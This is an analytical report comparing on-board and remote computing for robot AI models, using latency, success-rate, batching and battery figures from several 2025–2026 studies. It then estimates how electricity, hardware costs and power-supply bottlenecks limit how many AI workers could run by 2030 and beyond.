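Builders may run a model on the robot itself for reasons other than how much computing the work needs. In a 2025 announcement, Parada recommends Google's on-board model for jobs where delays matter or the connection is poor. Roth reports in *Google DeepMind's optimized AI model runs directly on robots* that the model also suits companies with strict security requirements, although Parada still considered the version that uses the cloud more powerful. Some buyers of household robots will not want images of their bedrooms and bathrooms to leave the house.

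Safety is another reason to keep some computing on the robot. Google DeepMind recommends separate low-level controllers for balance, force and collision avoidance, along with safety mechanisms specific to the hardware. An emergency stop has to work when the network fails, so some computing would stay onboard even if a remote model were free and perfectly reliable.

Running a robot's model on a server can be cheaper or more expensive than running it on board. A server can work for other customers while one robot is charging, whereas an on-board computer sits idle. But a robot needs answers within a fraction of a second, so its server has to run smaller batches, which save less energy. A robot maker may also prefer servers because it can charge a subscription, update every robot at once and keep its model's parameters secret.

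Figure's robot shows that a 7-billion-parameter model running on battery power can control a humanoid's upper body, but not that such a model is enough for a competent housekeeper. In the company's most ambitious demonstration of Helix 02, a robot unloads and reloads a dishwasher in four minutes, performing 61 separate actions without human help. Figure chose the demonstration and does not say how often the robot fails at it. The company says the robot worked from its own sensors, but not how large Helix 02's new System 2 is or where it runs.

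Google's more capable model also often fails at tasks where a competent person rarely would. *Gemini Robotics 2 Architecture* reports that, with 22-jointed hands, the model succeeded in 92 percent of attempts to unscrew light bulbs but only 36 percent of attempts to screw them in. It tied rubbish bags in 44 percent of attempts and swept into a dustpan in 32 percent.

More computing might help with such tasks, but so might better hands, touch sensors or training data. In October 2026, Tesla postponed customer deliveries of its Optimus humanoid to late 2027. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, blamed the hands, durability and AI, and that XPeng and Boston Dynamics face the same problems. A remote computer of any size could improve only the AI, so the hands would still wear out.

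## Tests of robots with on-board and remote computing

### The delay between seeing and moving

A robot with a remote computer always acts on slightly old images. It has to take each image, compress it and send it by radio. The server then has to run the model and send back an answer before the motors can respond.

A camera that takes 30 pictures a second takes one every 33 milliseconds, so the latest picture is 17 milliseconds old on average. For Wi-Fi 6, *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* assumes a delay of 3.5 milliseconds each way and an upload speed of 560 megabits a second. At that speed, three raw pictures of 640 by 480 pixels would take 40 milliseconds to upload. Lossless compression, which shrinks the files without changing any pixel, cuts this to about 6 milliseconds. Every 100 kilometres of fibre adds about a millisecond.

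Running the model is usually the slowest step. Pohland, Foukas and colleagues (2026) timed a VLA model called π0.5 in *Offload or Overload*. Each run took about 60 milliseconds on an A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, and 144 milliseconds on a Jetson Thor, the robot computer from the previous section. The budget below combines these figures. It also assumes 10 milliseconds for compressing and decompressing the pictures, and another 10 for the average wait until the robot's next movement command, at 50 commands a second.

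| Step, in milliseconds | Server in the building | Server 1,000 km away | Thor on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of the picture | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Compression and decompression | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Wi-Fi, including the upload | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| Distance | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Running the model | 60 | 60 | 144 |
| Wait for the next command | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 110 | 120 | 171 |

Moving the server 1,000 kilometres away adds less than a tenth to the delay. Both servers are faster than the on-board computer because the A100 saves more time than the network adds. The nearby server would lose this advantage if the network added another 61 milliseconds. This can easily happen, because cables don't run straight, routers make data wait in queues, and a busy Wi-Fi network can add tens of milliseconds. For a poorly connected cloud server, *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* assumes 100 milliseconds each way,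 which would bring the total delay to 310 milliseconds.

A nerve signal takes about 20 milliseconds to get from a person's brain to the hand, twice as long as light needs for the 2,000-kilometre round trip to the distant server. A person takes 200 to 250 milliseconds to press a button after a light comes on, so a robot using that server could respond to what it sees in about half the time. But the spinal cord corrects a sudden stretch of an arm muscle in about 30 milliseconds, and fingers tighten on a slipping glass in about 70, so a robot that relied on either server for such reflexes would react too late.

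### The Microsoft and Berkeley tests

Sara Pohland of UC Berkeley and six researchers at Microsoft published the π0.5 timings in March 2026, as part of a wider comparison of on-board and remote computers. They used three kinds of robot: a pair of SO-101 arms (about $300 each), the TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled robot ($2,000), and the Stretch 3, a wheeled robot with one arm ($25,000). The on-board computers were three NVIDIA boards: the Jetson Orin Nano with 8 gigabytes of memory, the Jetson AGX Orin with 32 and the Thor with 128. The remote computers were a cloud server with an A100 GPU and smaller servers near the robots. Wi-Fi 6 and a private 5G network connected the robots to the servers.

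The team ran each task 20 times on each computer. The percentages of attempts are success rates.

| Task | Robot | A100 server | Thor | Smaller boards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a labelled map from 30 seconds of video | TurtleBot 4 | baseline | 59% longer | AGX Orin: 383% longer |
| Check whether the lab door is open | Stretch 3 | 312 s | 360 s | AGX Orin: 511 s |
| Turn a corner and avoid a hidden obstacle | TurtleBot 4 | 100% | 100% | AGX Orin: 100%, Nano: 70% |
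| Pass a roll of tape between two arms and box it | SO-101 pair | 80% | 80% | AGX Orin: 30% |
| Plan how to grab a frying pan | none (recorded video) | 6.2 s per run | 19.3 s per run | does not fit |

A robot that maps, plans, moves around and handles objects needs several of these models in memory at once. Even without the frying-pan model, the others and the operating system take up about 50 gigabytes, which is too much for either of the smaller boards. Swapping models in and out takes many seconds, which is too long in the middle of a task.

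The AGX Orin did badly with the tape because it took 440 milliseconds to produce each batch of movements. The arms ran out of movements, stopped, and restarted with a jerk. Most failures came while picking up the tape or passing it across, where an error of a few centimetres is enough to make the arms drop it. The difference between 6 and 16 successes in 20 attempts is too large to blame on chance.

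Pohland and colleagues conclude that on-board chips are inadequate for these workloads. That is true of the smaller boards, but the Thor did better in their tests. It took more than twice as long as the A100 for each run of π0.5 but succeeded just as often, because the robot had queued movements to carry out during the wait. It also has enough memory for the 50 gigabytes of models. The Thor's main drawbacks are its price, its effect on battery life and its slower mapping.

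The frying-pan model, DreamZero, is a better example of a model that can't run on a robot's on-board computer. It predicts future video along with the movements, takes up more than 120 gigabytes, and has to produce each output in under a second. Even the A100 took six seconds, and so far only servers with several of the newest data-centre chips are fast enough.

To test the effect of distance, the team ran π0.5 on a DGX Spark, a desktop computer slower than the A100, and added a random delay averaging 10 milliseconds in each direction. Success with the tape fell from 80 to 70 percent. Switching to the A100 brought it back to 80 percent, so a faster chip can make up for a slower network. In the obstacle test, a similar delay cut success from 100 to 80 percent. The paper does not report how many attempts the delay tests used. If there were 20 again, success with the tape fell from 16 attempts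 to 14, which could easily be chance. Delay lowered success in both tests, as expected, but the results are weak evidence about the size of the effect.

The three cameras on the SO-101 arms produce about 100 megabits a second with lossless compression. Ordinary video compression reduced this to 12 or 6.5 megabits a second, but the arms then failed more often. The team puts the loss in performance at nearly 20 percent in the worst cases, for both handling objects and mapping.

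In the mapping test, a moving robot seemed to need many views more than sharp ones. At full quality, which took 20 megabits a second, the TurtleBot's map contained 59 kinds of object. With pictures a quarter as wide and high, the robot needed only 1.7 megabits a second and still found 81 percent of them. Sending sharp pictures just once a second took about the same bandwidth, but the robot found only 71 percent.

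### How much faster a server is

The strongest case for servers comes from a calculation. VLA-Perf, the performance model in *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?*, assumes that each operation takes whichever is longer, the arithmetic or the reading of memory:

time = max(operations ÷ computing speed, bytes ÷ memory speed)

The total is the sum of these times and the network delay. By this method, the model π0 takes 53 milliseconds on a Thor and 3.2 on a B100, a newer data-centre chip. With the delay of a 5G network, the B100's answer would still arrive in 28 milliseconds. The on-board computer is faster only when the network is very poor, such as a 4G link or a distant, badly connected data centre. These are best-case figures. The paper checks its predictions against one real system, an optimised version of π0 on a gaming graphics card, which reached 73 to 83 percent of the predicted speed.

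Larger models widen the gap. The paper scales π0 up to 16.7 billion parameters, and a Thor could run that version only twice a second, compared with about 40 times a second for a B100. At 81 billion parameters, the model no longer fits on the Thor, but the B100 could still run it nearly ten times a second.

In *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories*, Adamopoulos, Fakhri and colleagues (2026) found a smaller advantage for the servers. They timed four VLA models on servers and on a Thor limited to 70 watts, about half its maximum. With a Wi-Fi 7 delay included, the servers answered up to three times faster. The researchers took their network delays from VLA-Perf instead of measuring them, so the two studies are not independent on that point.

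*Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a test of a navigation model with 4 billion parameters on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. The gap between remote and on-board computing almost disappeared, with an average delay of 196 milliseconds using a remote server and 204 using a Thor computer on the robot. The remote delay varied more and sometimes jumped, so the team considers the on-board version more dependable for jobs such as following a moving person.

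The Thor may have kept up because the team had tuned the model for it, with eight-bit numbers and specialised software. With similar tuning, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-HWBench*, made π0.5 run 7.2 times faster on a Thor. Compiling the program made it 2.5 times faster, specialised software a further 1.8 times, and less precise numbers another 1.6 times. Published timings for the same model on the same board can therefore differ widely. Pohland and colleagues measured 144 milliseconds for π0.5, while Cao, Oi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-ULAP*, cite 458 milliseconds from another group.

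Xu and colleagues also timed 18 open VLA models on the Thor without this tuning. One run took from 77 milliseconds to 6.3 seconds, depending on the model. They tested one model in two versions, for a total of 19 setups, and 10 of these could produce at least 20 movements a second, the rate at which the simulated robot carried them out. Model size explained at most 15 percent of the variation in speed. GR00T N1.7 and VLA-0 both have between 3 and 4 billion parameters, but VLA-0 is 53 times slower because it generates its movements as 208 tokens, one after another. So when a model is too slow on a robot's own computer, a better model design may help more than a bigger computer or a remote one.

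Tuning speeds up servers too, so they will probably remain faster than on-board computers. But once the on-board computer is fast enough for the job, the server's extra speed makes little difference. The fastest specialised software exists for only two of the 18 models, so most robot builders can't yet count on a sevenfold speedup.

### Fleets that share a server

A robot runs its model to get a batch of movements, then spends about half a second carrying them out, which leaves the chip free for other robots. Pohland and colleagues found that an A100 processed one π0.5 request in 63 milliseconds and four together in 158. Four robots could therefore share the A100 and wait only about 10 percent longer than if each had its own Thor. Batching worked better for a small language model, where four requests took 12 percent longer than one. It barely helped a model that outlines objects in pictures,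 because a single picture already occupies the chip.

Adamopoulos and colleagues built software to schedule such requests and tested it with simulated robots, each asking for new movements twice a second. An answer counted as on time if it arrived at least as fast as the robot's own 70-watt Thor could have produced it. One RTX 6000 Pro graphics card served an average of 20 robots with at least 98 percent of answers on time. A server with four cards handled 64 robots doing eight different jobs. At the prices the team gives, $5,500 for a Thor and $16,000 for the card, sharing one card among 20 robots cuts the cost of the chips almost sevenfold, excluding the rest of the server and the network.

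With 98 percent of answers on time, a robot that sends two requests a second gets a late answer about every 25 seconds. A robot with movements still in its queue would hardly be affected, but several late answers in a row could make it stop. When the team replaced the local server with a well-connected cloud server, the share of answers that arrived on time fell by about a fifth at the heaviest load.

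Robots that share a chip or a network can also slow each other down. When Pohland and colleagues ran the mapping model on the same A100 as π0.5, the arms waited 75 percent longer for their movements under the chip's normal scheduling, and more than three times as long under another common setting. Reserving 90 percent of the chip for π0.5 cut the extra wait to 3 percent, but each mapping step then took 3.6 times as long. On the Wi-Fi network, robots sending 50 megabits a second each raised another device's average round-trip time to nearly 25 milliseconds, with wide variation. A factory that shares one server among many robots therefore has to prioritize their requests on both the chip and the wireless network.

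### Splitting the work

Another approach is to put a large model on the server and a small one in the robot. One way to do this is to split an existing model, as Google did with its 2025 cloud system. In π0, however, the small part that chooses the movements needs all the large part's intermediate results, so the robot would have to download them. VLA-Perf estimates that this would take 44 milliseconds over Wi-Fi 7 and 258 over 5G. With either network, the robot would be slower than one that ran the whole model on its on-board Thor.

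Splitting the computing between a robot and a server works better if the robot never has to wait for the server. *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, CloudEdgeVLA. A model with 7 billion parameters runs on the server and sends the robot a list of numbers that works as a plan. A small network on the robot combines the latest plan it has received, however old, with a fresh picture to compute the robot's movements.

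The two parts learn to tolerate old plans during training. For each moment in a recorded demonstration, the server's model makes one plan from the current picture and another from a picture up to 20 steps old. The small network has to produce the correct current movement from both, and training reduces

(1 − λ) × error with the fresh plan + λ × error with the old plan

where λ starts at zero and rises during the early part of training. Details such as the exact position of the hand are useless in an old plan because they have already changed. The server's model therefore learns to send mainly what stays true for longer, such as which object to pick up and where to put it. The robot's own network learns to get the details from the fresh picture.

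In simulated tasks, the system succeeded 92 to 98 percent of the time without delay, and 64 to 78 percent of the time with plans up to 40 steps old, about two seconds at 20 steps a second. With plans that old, VLASH, an earlier method that accounts for the robot's own movement during the delay, fell to between 0 and 6 percent. The system tolerated delay mostly because it was trained on old plans, but the fresh picture also helped. In one set of tasks with plans up to 10 steps old, removing the picture cut success from 94 to 81 percent.

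Peng and colleagues repeated the comparison with a real robot arm that had to put a toy bear in a box. In half of the trials, someone moved the target while the arm was reaching.

| Added round-trip delay | CloudEdgeVLA, target still | CloudEdgeVLA, target moved | VLASH, target still | VLASH, target moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| 400 ms | 90% | 90% | 60% | 30% |
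| 1,000 ms | 80% | 70% | 0% | 0% |

Each figure comes from only ten attempts, so the small differences could easily be due to chance. The gap at one second is clear enough, with 15 successes in 20 attempts against none. The local half ran on a workstation with a desktop graphics card, so the test doesn't show that it would run as well on a robot's on-board computer.

Cao and colleagues used a much smaller local model and called the server less often. Their predictor has 7.4 million parameters, about a four-hundredth as many as GR00T N1.7, the VLA model on the server. It predicts the next 16 movements from the current images, the joint positions and the last few movements. The server makes the first decision, and after that the local predictor handles about three decisions in four. The predictor doesn't need the large model's intermediate results, so the large model needs no retraining.

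The team tested this on an SO-101 arm that put a ping-pong ball in a bowl or a glue stick in a cup, with 75 attempts per task. When the objects were in places the demonstrations had not covered, the combined system succeeded 88 percent of the time with the ball and every time with the glue stick. GR00T alone had the same success rates, but the combined system made 70 to 72 percent fewer calls to the server.

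The energy saving is just as large. One local prediction on an Orin Nano, the smallest NVIDIA board in these tests, takes 21 milliseconds and uses 0.12 joules more than the board would use idling, while one run of GR00T on a server card takes 289 milliseconds and 40 joules. Cao and colleagues estimate that the arrangement saves about 70 percent of the energy per completed task, including the server's use. They measured the board separately because the arm's local model ran on a Mac during the trials.

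The local predictor can also raise the robot's success rate. In two simulated tasks with moving obstacles, the large model's answers arrived three steps late. Letting the predictor make half of the decisions raised success from 78 to 89 percent in one task and from 50 to 66 percent in the other. But the predictor only works on tasks it was trained on, so the robot would need the server for every decision in a new chore until someone trained the predictor on it.

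Qwen Team's system splits the work at a higher level, much as Google's planner does. A large language model breaks a goal into short written instructions, such as to find a particular room, and the navigation model carries them out.

### Gaps in the network

A mobile robot can also drive out of range. Liu, Ohsita and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Aware Robot Execution for Cloud Inference under Spatially Heterogeneous Connectivity*, simulated a small wheeled robot crossing an office building, with Wi-Fi coverage based on signal strengths measured in a real building. Reception was good in the offices but not in parts of the corridors. A cloud model took about six seconds to choose each new waypoint, five or six metres further on.

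When a robot drove to each waypoint, stopped and asked for the next one, it reached its goal in only 33 to 42 percent of runs, because it sometimes stopped where it couldn't get a message through. Asking every ten seconds while driving raised this to between 78 and 98 percent, depending on the distance between waypoints. In the best method, the robot worked out how long the next answer would take, used a map of the signal to pick a spot with good reception on the way, and sent its request from there. It succeeded in 94.5 to 100 percent of runs and almost never had to wait.

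The simulated coverage never changed, whereas real reception varies as people move and doors close. Liu and colleagues also gave the robot a complete map of the signal, which a robot entering an unfamiliar house would not have. Still, the simulation suggests that a robot can manage with patchy coverage if it can plan a few seconds ahead. A robot in a cellar with no signal would have to rely on its own computer.

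### How much battery life a remote computer saves

The Stretch 3 has a 216 watt-hour battery, and its sensors and motors draw about 30 watts. A 70-watt on-board computer would raise the total to 100 watts and drain the battery in a little over two hours. Pohland and colleagues considered replacing the computer with a Raspberry Pi, a small 6-watt board that only sends and receives data. This would lower the total to 36 watts, and the battery would last six hours.

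The team's headline figure, that a large board drains the battery up to 160 percent faster, comes from the same kind of calculation. They measured each board's power use while it ran the models and calculated battery life from that, without running a battery flat. A drain 160 percent faster would shorten battery life by about 62 percent, but Adamopoulos and colleagues cite the same study for a cut in battery life of up to 45 percent.

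A humanoid gains much less, because its motors use most of the energy. In the table, computing is assumed to take 70 of the 460 watts that the Figure 03 draws from its 2.3 kilowatt-hour battery.

| Robot | Computing | Total power | Battery life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stretch 3 | 70 W on board | 100 W | 2.2 hours |
| Stretch 3 | 6 W, remote server | 36 W | 6.0 hours |
| Figure 03 | 70 W on board | 460 W | 5.0 hours |
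| Figure 03 | 6 W, remote server | 396 W | 5.8 hours |

The same change nearly triples the Stretch's working time but gives the humanoid only about 50 minutes more. Battery life is therefore a weak reason to move today's models off a humanoid robot.

The 6 watts may also be too low for a robot that streams video. Cao and colleagues cite measurements showing that sending one picture over Wi-Fi takes hundreds of millijoules. At 200 millijoules per picture, three cameras each sending 30 pictures a second would use 18 watts, which would cut the Stretch's six hours to four. If the cameras sent pictures only when the robot needed new movements, twice a second, they would use just over 1 watt.

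### What a robot still needs

A robot controlled by a remote computer doesn't have to carry the memory a large model needs or the battery to run the model. A model whose hardware fills a quarter of a rack and draws 45 kilowatts could direct a robot that weighs less than a person. The model's size then limits how many robots the servers can support, but not which kinds of robot can use it.

Remote computing still requires enough servers and network capacity. At 16 robots per graphics card, the rate in the factory study's largest test, a warehouse with 1,000 robots would need about 63 cards. The radio link could be harder to provide. A Wi-Fi 6 access point with 560 megabits a second of upload capacity can serve only five robots if each sends lossless video at 100 megabits a second. Compressing the video to 12 megabits a second raises that to 46 robots, but more tasks fail. An 80-megabit 5G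 connection could carry six compressed streams but no lossless ones. Sending lossless still pictures twice a second would take roughly 7 megabits a second per robot, and is probably the better choice for a robot that carries out its movements in batches.

Each robot still needs its own computer for reflexes and emergency stops, but the split designs show that it can be small. An Orin Nano can run the 7.4-million-parameter predictor, but not a model that could take over any chore.

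All these tests used today's robot models, mostly with fewer than 8 billion parameters, on tasks such as boxing a roll of tape. None of these models does household or factory work as well as a competent person. If human-level physical work requires a much larger model, there is a stronger case for running it on a remote computer, because it won't fit on the robot, but it may also take longer to answer. VLA-Perf finds that running time grows roughly in proportion to model size. At that rate, a trillion-parameter model would take about 1.3 seconds per run on a B100, if it fitted on one, and operators would have to spread it over many chips to get faster answers. The toy-bear trials suggest that a robot can cope with a delay of about a second when its local network already knows the task. Nobody has yet tested whether a small local network could carry out a much more capable model's plans for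 work new to both the robot and its trainers.

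## Electricity costs, power supply and the number of AI workers

A remote server can do office work or direct a robot, so most copies of an AI system can run wherever electricity is cheap and the connection is good. The remaining limits on their spread are the hourly cost of their work and the number of copies that the available power and chips can support.

### The break-even power

If electricity were a machine's only cost, the machine would be cheaper than a person as long as it drew less than

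P = w / p

where w is the person's hourly wage and p is the price of a kilowatt-hour. At $15 an hour and 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, P is 150 kilowatts, as much as 7,500 brains use. For a professional who earns $100 an hour, it is a megawatt, or 50,000 brains. These numbers are so large because a person's time costs far more than the energy behind it.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, wrote that nobody would mind if a human-level server had 10,000 times the size and power consumption of a brain, because its electricity would still cost less than his local minimum wage. A reader calculated that 10,000 brains at 20 watts each would use 200 kilowatts. Even at 9 cents per kilowatt-hour, about the cheapest electricity in the United States at the time, that would cost $18 an hour, more than the highest state minimum wage the reader knew of, which was $15.

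Byrnes had assumed that the brain uses 12 watts, which gives an electricity cost of $12 an hour, below the Massachusetts minimum wage of $14.25. He couldn't remember where he had heard the 12-watt figure, but he pointed to an article that also used it. The article took a fifth of a woman's resting energy use, about 13 watts, and rounded it down. He accepted the correction and changed 10,000 brains' worth of power to 1,000, which brings the cost to $2 an hour. The original claim was too high by a factor of only 1.4, since the formula allows about 7,100 brains' worth of power at the minimum wage.

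The reader also mistakenly thought a large American house could almost supply the machine's 200 kilowatts. They calculated that a 200-ampere connection at 120 volts, with a 20 percent safety margin, would allow 192 kilowatts, but the correct figure is 19. The reader had recently been quoted about 40 cents per kilowatt-hour for power, cooling and space in a data centre. At that price, the machine would cost $80 an hour to run, excluding the chips.

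### Adding the hardware

Cannell estimated that a thousand graphics chips could run a thousand copies of one model, using a kilowatt for each AI worker. Cannell put the cost of power and cooling at about $2,000 a year per copy. Renting the chips, with power included, would cost about $5,000 a year per copy at the cheapest prices and $20,000 for the professional chips that data centres use. At those rental prices, a copy that worked every hour of the year would cost between 57 cents and $2.28 an hour.

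Cannell did not think this made AI workers overwhelmingly cheaper than people. Cannell expected the advantage to be small or nil for low-paid physical work and perhaps tenfold for programmers and researchers, and expected a rush to buy chips to soon push up their price. A customer also couldn't buy a single copy at this rate, because the thousand chips are needed to hold the model in memory. Running one copy therefore costs almost as much as running a thousand, or up to $20 million a year.

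One critic objected that energy efficiency was irrelevant to the future of AI. If a machine was smarter than the mathematician John von Neumann and a thousand times faster, the critic argued, nobody would care that it used ten thousand times as much energy per computation. The critic granted that extreme energy use could make an AI impractical, but said that needing a billion kilograms of cheese a second would too, and designers don't worry about cheese. The critic estimated that energy made up less than a tenth of the cost of computing and concluded that designers were free to waste it.

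Cannell replied that a machine a billion times less efficient than a brain would cost too much to train, and that even a factor of 10,000 would make an AI worker uncompetitive. The limit would be even tighter for robots. The critic agreed about the factor of a billion, and both accepted that a factor of 100 or 1,000 would not prevent human-level AI. Much of their disagreement was therefore about whether a limit counts as a constraint if nobody has reached it yet. They also disagreed about later machines. Cannell expected that once ordinary chips stopped improving, efficient, brain-like chips would win because they could run many different minds quickly for the same money.

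Current prices support the critic on the share of energy in the cost. An advanced AI data centre costs $40,000 to $50,000 to build for each kilowatt it can use, chips included, which is five to ten times as much per kilowatt as a nuclear power station. If a data centre costing $45,000 per kilowatt runs at full power for five years, the construction cost comes to $1.03 for every kilowatt-hour it uses. Adding this cost, c, to the formula gives

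P = w / (p + c)

At $15 an hour, the break-even power drops from 150 kilowatts to 15 / (0.10 + 1.03), or about 13 kilowatts. Electricity is only 9 percent of the total cost, so doubling its price would lower the break-even power by less than a tenth, to about 12 kilowatts.

| Hourly wage | Electricity only | With hardware, always busy | With hardware, busy 1,760 hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | 150 kW | 13 kW | 2.9 kW |
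| $30 | 300 kW | 27 kW | 5.8 kW |
| $100 | 1,000 kW | 89 kW | 19 kW |

The last column is for a machine that runs only during a person's working hours, so the work done in each hour has to cover the cost of about five hours of hardware. All these figures are somewhat too high because they leave out interest, repairs and staff, but they are much more realistic than the column for electricity alone. A 150-kilowatt machine would cost $6.75 million to build and do $131,000 worth of minimum-wage work a year, so nobody would build one for that purpose.

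The 10-trillion-parameter model in NVIDIA's comparisons needs about 45 kilowatts of accelerators. If only one customer used them, they would cost $51 an hour, which is too much to replace a cashier but about half the pay of a $100-an-hour lawyer. If many customers shared them, the price of one AI worker's output could fall far below that. The 830 watt-hours that a small agent used to repair a bug cost about 8 cents.

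### How many workers 100 gigawatts can run

The International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, forecasts in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that data centres' electricity use will rise from 485 terawatt-hours (billions of kilowatt-hours) in 2025 to 950 in 2030. That is an average power draw of 55 gigawatts in 2025 and 108 in 2030.

Only part of this is for AI. The IEA expects the electricity use of AI-focused data centres to triple by 2030. If other data centres use at least as much in 2030 as they do now, AI-focused ones can use at most about 700 terawatt-hours, or an average of 80 gigawatts. 100 gigawatts is therefore a generous round estimate for AI in 2030. The table divides this estimate by several levels of power per AI worker, where a worker is a copy that does one employee's job. The last column instead divides all the electricity the world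 used in 2025, which the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) gives as 28,600 terawatt-hours, an average of 3,300 gigawatts.

| Power per AI worker | Workers per gigawatt | Workers on 100 gigawatts | Workers on all the world's electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kW (Cannell) | 1 million | 100 million | 3.3 billion |
| 13 kW (break-even with hardware at $15) | 77,000 | 7.7 million | 250 million |
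| 45 kW (a large model with one user) | 22,000 | 2.2 million | 73 million |
| 150 kW (break-even on electricity at $15) | 6,700 | 670,000 | 22 million |

An AI copy running continuously works about as many hours as five full-time employees. If each copy used one kilowatt, 100 gigawatts would power enough copies to match the working hours of 500 million people, roughly three times the American labour force. At 150 kilowatts per copy, the same supply would match the hours of only 3.3 million people, or 2 percent of that labour force.

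Supply can therefore limit the number of AI workers even when each one is cheap. Suppose a 45-kilowatt machine costs $51 an hour and does legal work worth $100 an hour. Law firms would want as many as they could get, but 100 gigawatts would power only 2.2 million of them, which would do the work of about 11 million people. The firms would then bid up the price of power and chips. With hardware costs unchanged, the owner of such a machine could pay $1.19 per kilowatt-hour, twelve times the assumed price, before a person became cheaper. The available machines would go to the best-paid work, and people would keep doing the other work for longer.

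The power needed per AI worker can change much faster than the power supply. The IEA forecasts that data-centre electricity use will grow by about 14 percent a year, and reports that the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold every year. That rate of decline probably doesn't apply to skilled work, because the tasks people give to AI are changing too, and agents can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as simple text. But if the power needed per worker only halved each year, after five years the same supply could run 32 times as many workers, or 63 times as many with the forecast growth.

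### What slows new supply

The world as a whole can supply 100 gigawatts. The IEA expects global electricity use to reach 30,700 terawatt-hours in 2027, growing by 100 gigawatts about every ten months. But most of that growth is for factories, appliances, cooling and cars, and much of it is far from where companies want to build. In the United States, according to the IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth*, annual electricity use for all purposes will rise by a little over 420 terawatt-hours in five years, equivalent to 48 gigawatts of continuous power.

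A company can build a data centre in two or three years, but the IEA's *Energy demand from AI* says the power system around it takes longer. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026) shows the main bottlenecks on a timeline that runs to six years: gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, new transmission lines, memory chips and the advanced packaging that joins chips together. Orders for gas turbines rose 70 percent in 2025. The IEA expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that holds a model's parameters, to last until at least the end of 2027, and more electricity would not relieve it.

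Local opposition can also delay projects, and the IEA reports that it is growing. Of the 21 large AI data centres that American developers are building, 19 are within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people, according to Kauf. Many proposed data centres will also never be built. In Britain, 140 proposed data centres could need 50 gigawatts in total, 5 more than the country's current peak demand, according to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*.

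Companies are spending heavily to get round these delays. Five of them invested more than $400 billion in 2025, mostly in data centres, and plan about 75 percent more for 2026. That is more than the world invests in producing oil and gas. At $45,000 per kilowatt, the roughly $700 billion planned for 2026 would buy about 16 gigawatts, so a 100-gigawatt build-out would take more than six years at that rate. The companies can no longer pay for all of it out of their own funds, so the pace depends on whether investors keep expecting a profit.

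Technology companies spend some of their money directly on power. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that they signed about 40 percent of all corporate contracts for renewable electricity that year. Their conditional agreements to buy power from small modular nuclear reactors have grown from 25 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 45 gigawatts. These agreements may help get the reactors built, but they don't supply any electricity yet.

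Other developers plan to avoid the wait for a grid connection by burning gas on site. Kauf counts 47 gigawatts of such projects in the United States. The IEA's satellite images show that only about a fifth have begun clearing land or building. A site without a grid connection needs spare generators, because the load of an AI data centre can swing by more than half its rated power within a second. The IEA calculates that developers must build 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than the data centre uses, so the 47 gigawatts could reliably serve only 28 to 36 gigawatts of computing. These projects may not be faster than waiting for the grid, because they need the same scarce turbines that other buyers want. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas for data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States.

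The IEA's central forecast for data-centre electricity consumption in 2030 has hardly changed in a year, although investment has boomed. It was 945 terawatt-hours in 2025 and is 950 now. The IEA thinks the bottlenecks have made much faster growth before 2030 less likely, but sees a chance of higher growth afterwards, once manufacturers have expanded. The 2025 forecast also included a "Lift-Off" case, in which consumption roughly triples by 2030. Investors have bid up shares in makers of turbines and electrical equipment because of AI, but not shares in the energy sector as a whole, for which AI demand is still too small to matter much.

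### Machines that build more machines

Shulman expects much faster growth once AI and robots can do the building themselves. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he calculates that an H100 chip, which costs about $30,000, would earn back its price in 300 hours if it could do work worth $100 an hour. He acknowledges that an H100 has roughly enough computing speed to match a brain but too little memory, so the calculation applies to a large group of chips that together run many copies of an AI.

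Rapid expansion would make chips more expensive, because manufacturers would have to recover the cost of their factories sooner. TSMC, the largest maker of advanced chips, had revenue of about $70 billion in 2022 and owned about $100 billion of plant and equipment. To recover that $100 billion in a single year, it would have had to charge about 2.4 times as much. Even if the price of a finished chip rose by the same factor, it would pay for itself in about a month of continuous work.

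The power supply could grow quickly too. Shulman says that the best solar panels in sunny deserts take about two-thirds of a year to produce the energy used to make them, and that the price of solar panels has dropped from $1,800 a watt in the 1950s to about $1. He thinks solar capacity could double every month after another tenfold improvement. He cites duckweed, a small water plant that doubles in a couple of days, as proof that physics allows such growth.

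Shulman's account is consistent with the IEA's forecast because he is describing what happens after machines can replace the people who build factories and power lines. Today's robots can't, as their trouble with light bulbs and dustpans shows. Permits are another obstacle, and Shulman concedes that rich countries often restrict construction. He expects some governments to allow it if it would make their economies many times larger, as Dubai allowed it during its building boom. A delay in one country would then matter less, although a shortage of a part made by only one factory could delay construction in every country.

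Shulman treats sunlight as the long-run limit on power. About 2 × 10¹⁷ watts reach the top of the atmosphere, and capturing 5 or 10 percent would give each person a million watts. That could run 50,000 brain equivalents, or 10,000 human-sized robots that each use 100 watts, as a human body does. Both numbers assume machines as efficient as living things. The same power would run 1,000 AI workers per person at Cannell's figure of one kilowatt each, or six or seven at 150 kilowatts each. So even very inefficient machines could eventually outnumber people, if someone built the power supply.

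Shulman values the work of the 50,000 brain equivalents at more than $50 billion a year per person, at today's wages for skilled work. At $100 an hour, 50,000 copies working all 8,760 hours of the year would produce slightly less, about $44 billion. The assumed wage is a bigger problem than this difference, because nobody would pay $100 for an hour of legal advice if each client could call on thousands of lawyers. The figure therefore indicates how much work the machines could do, not how much people would earn from it.

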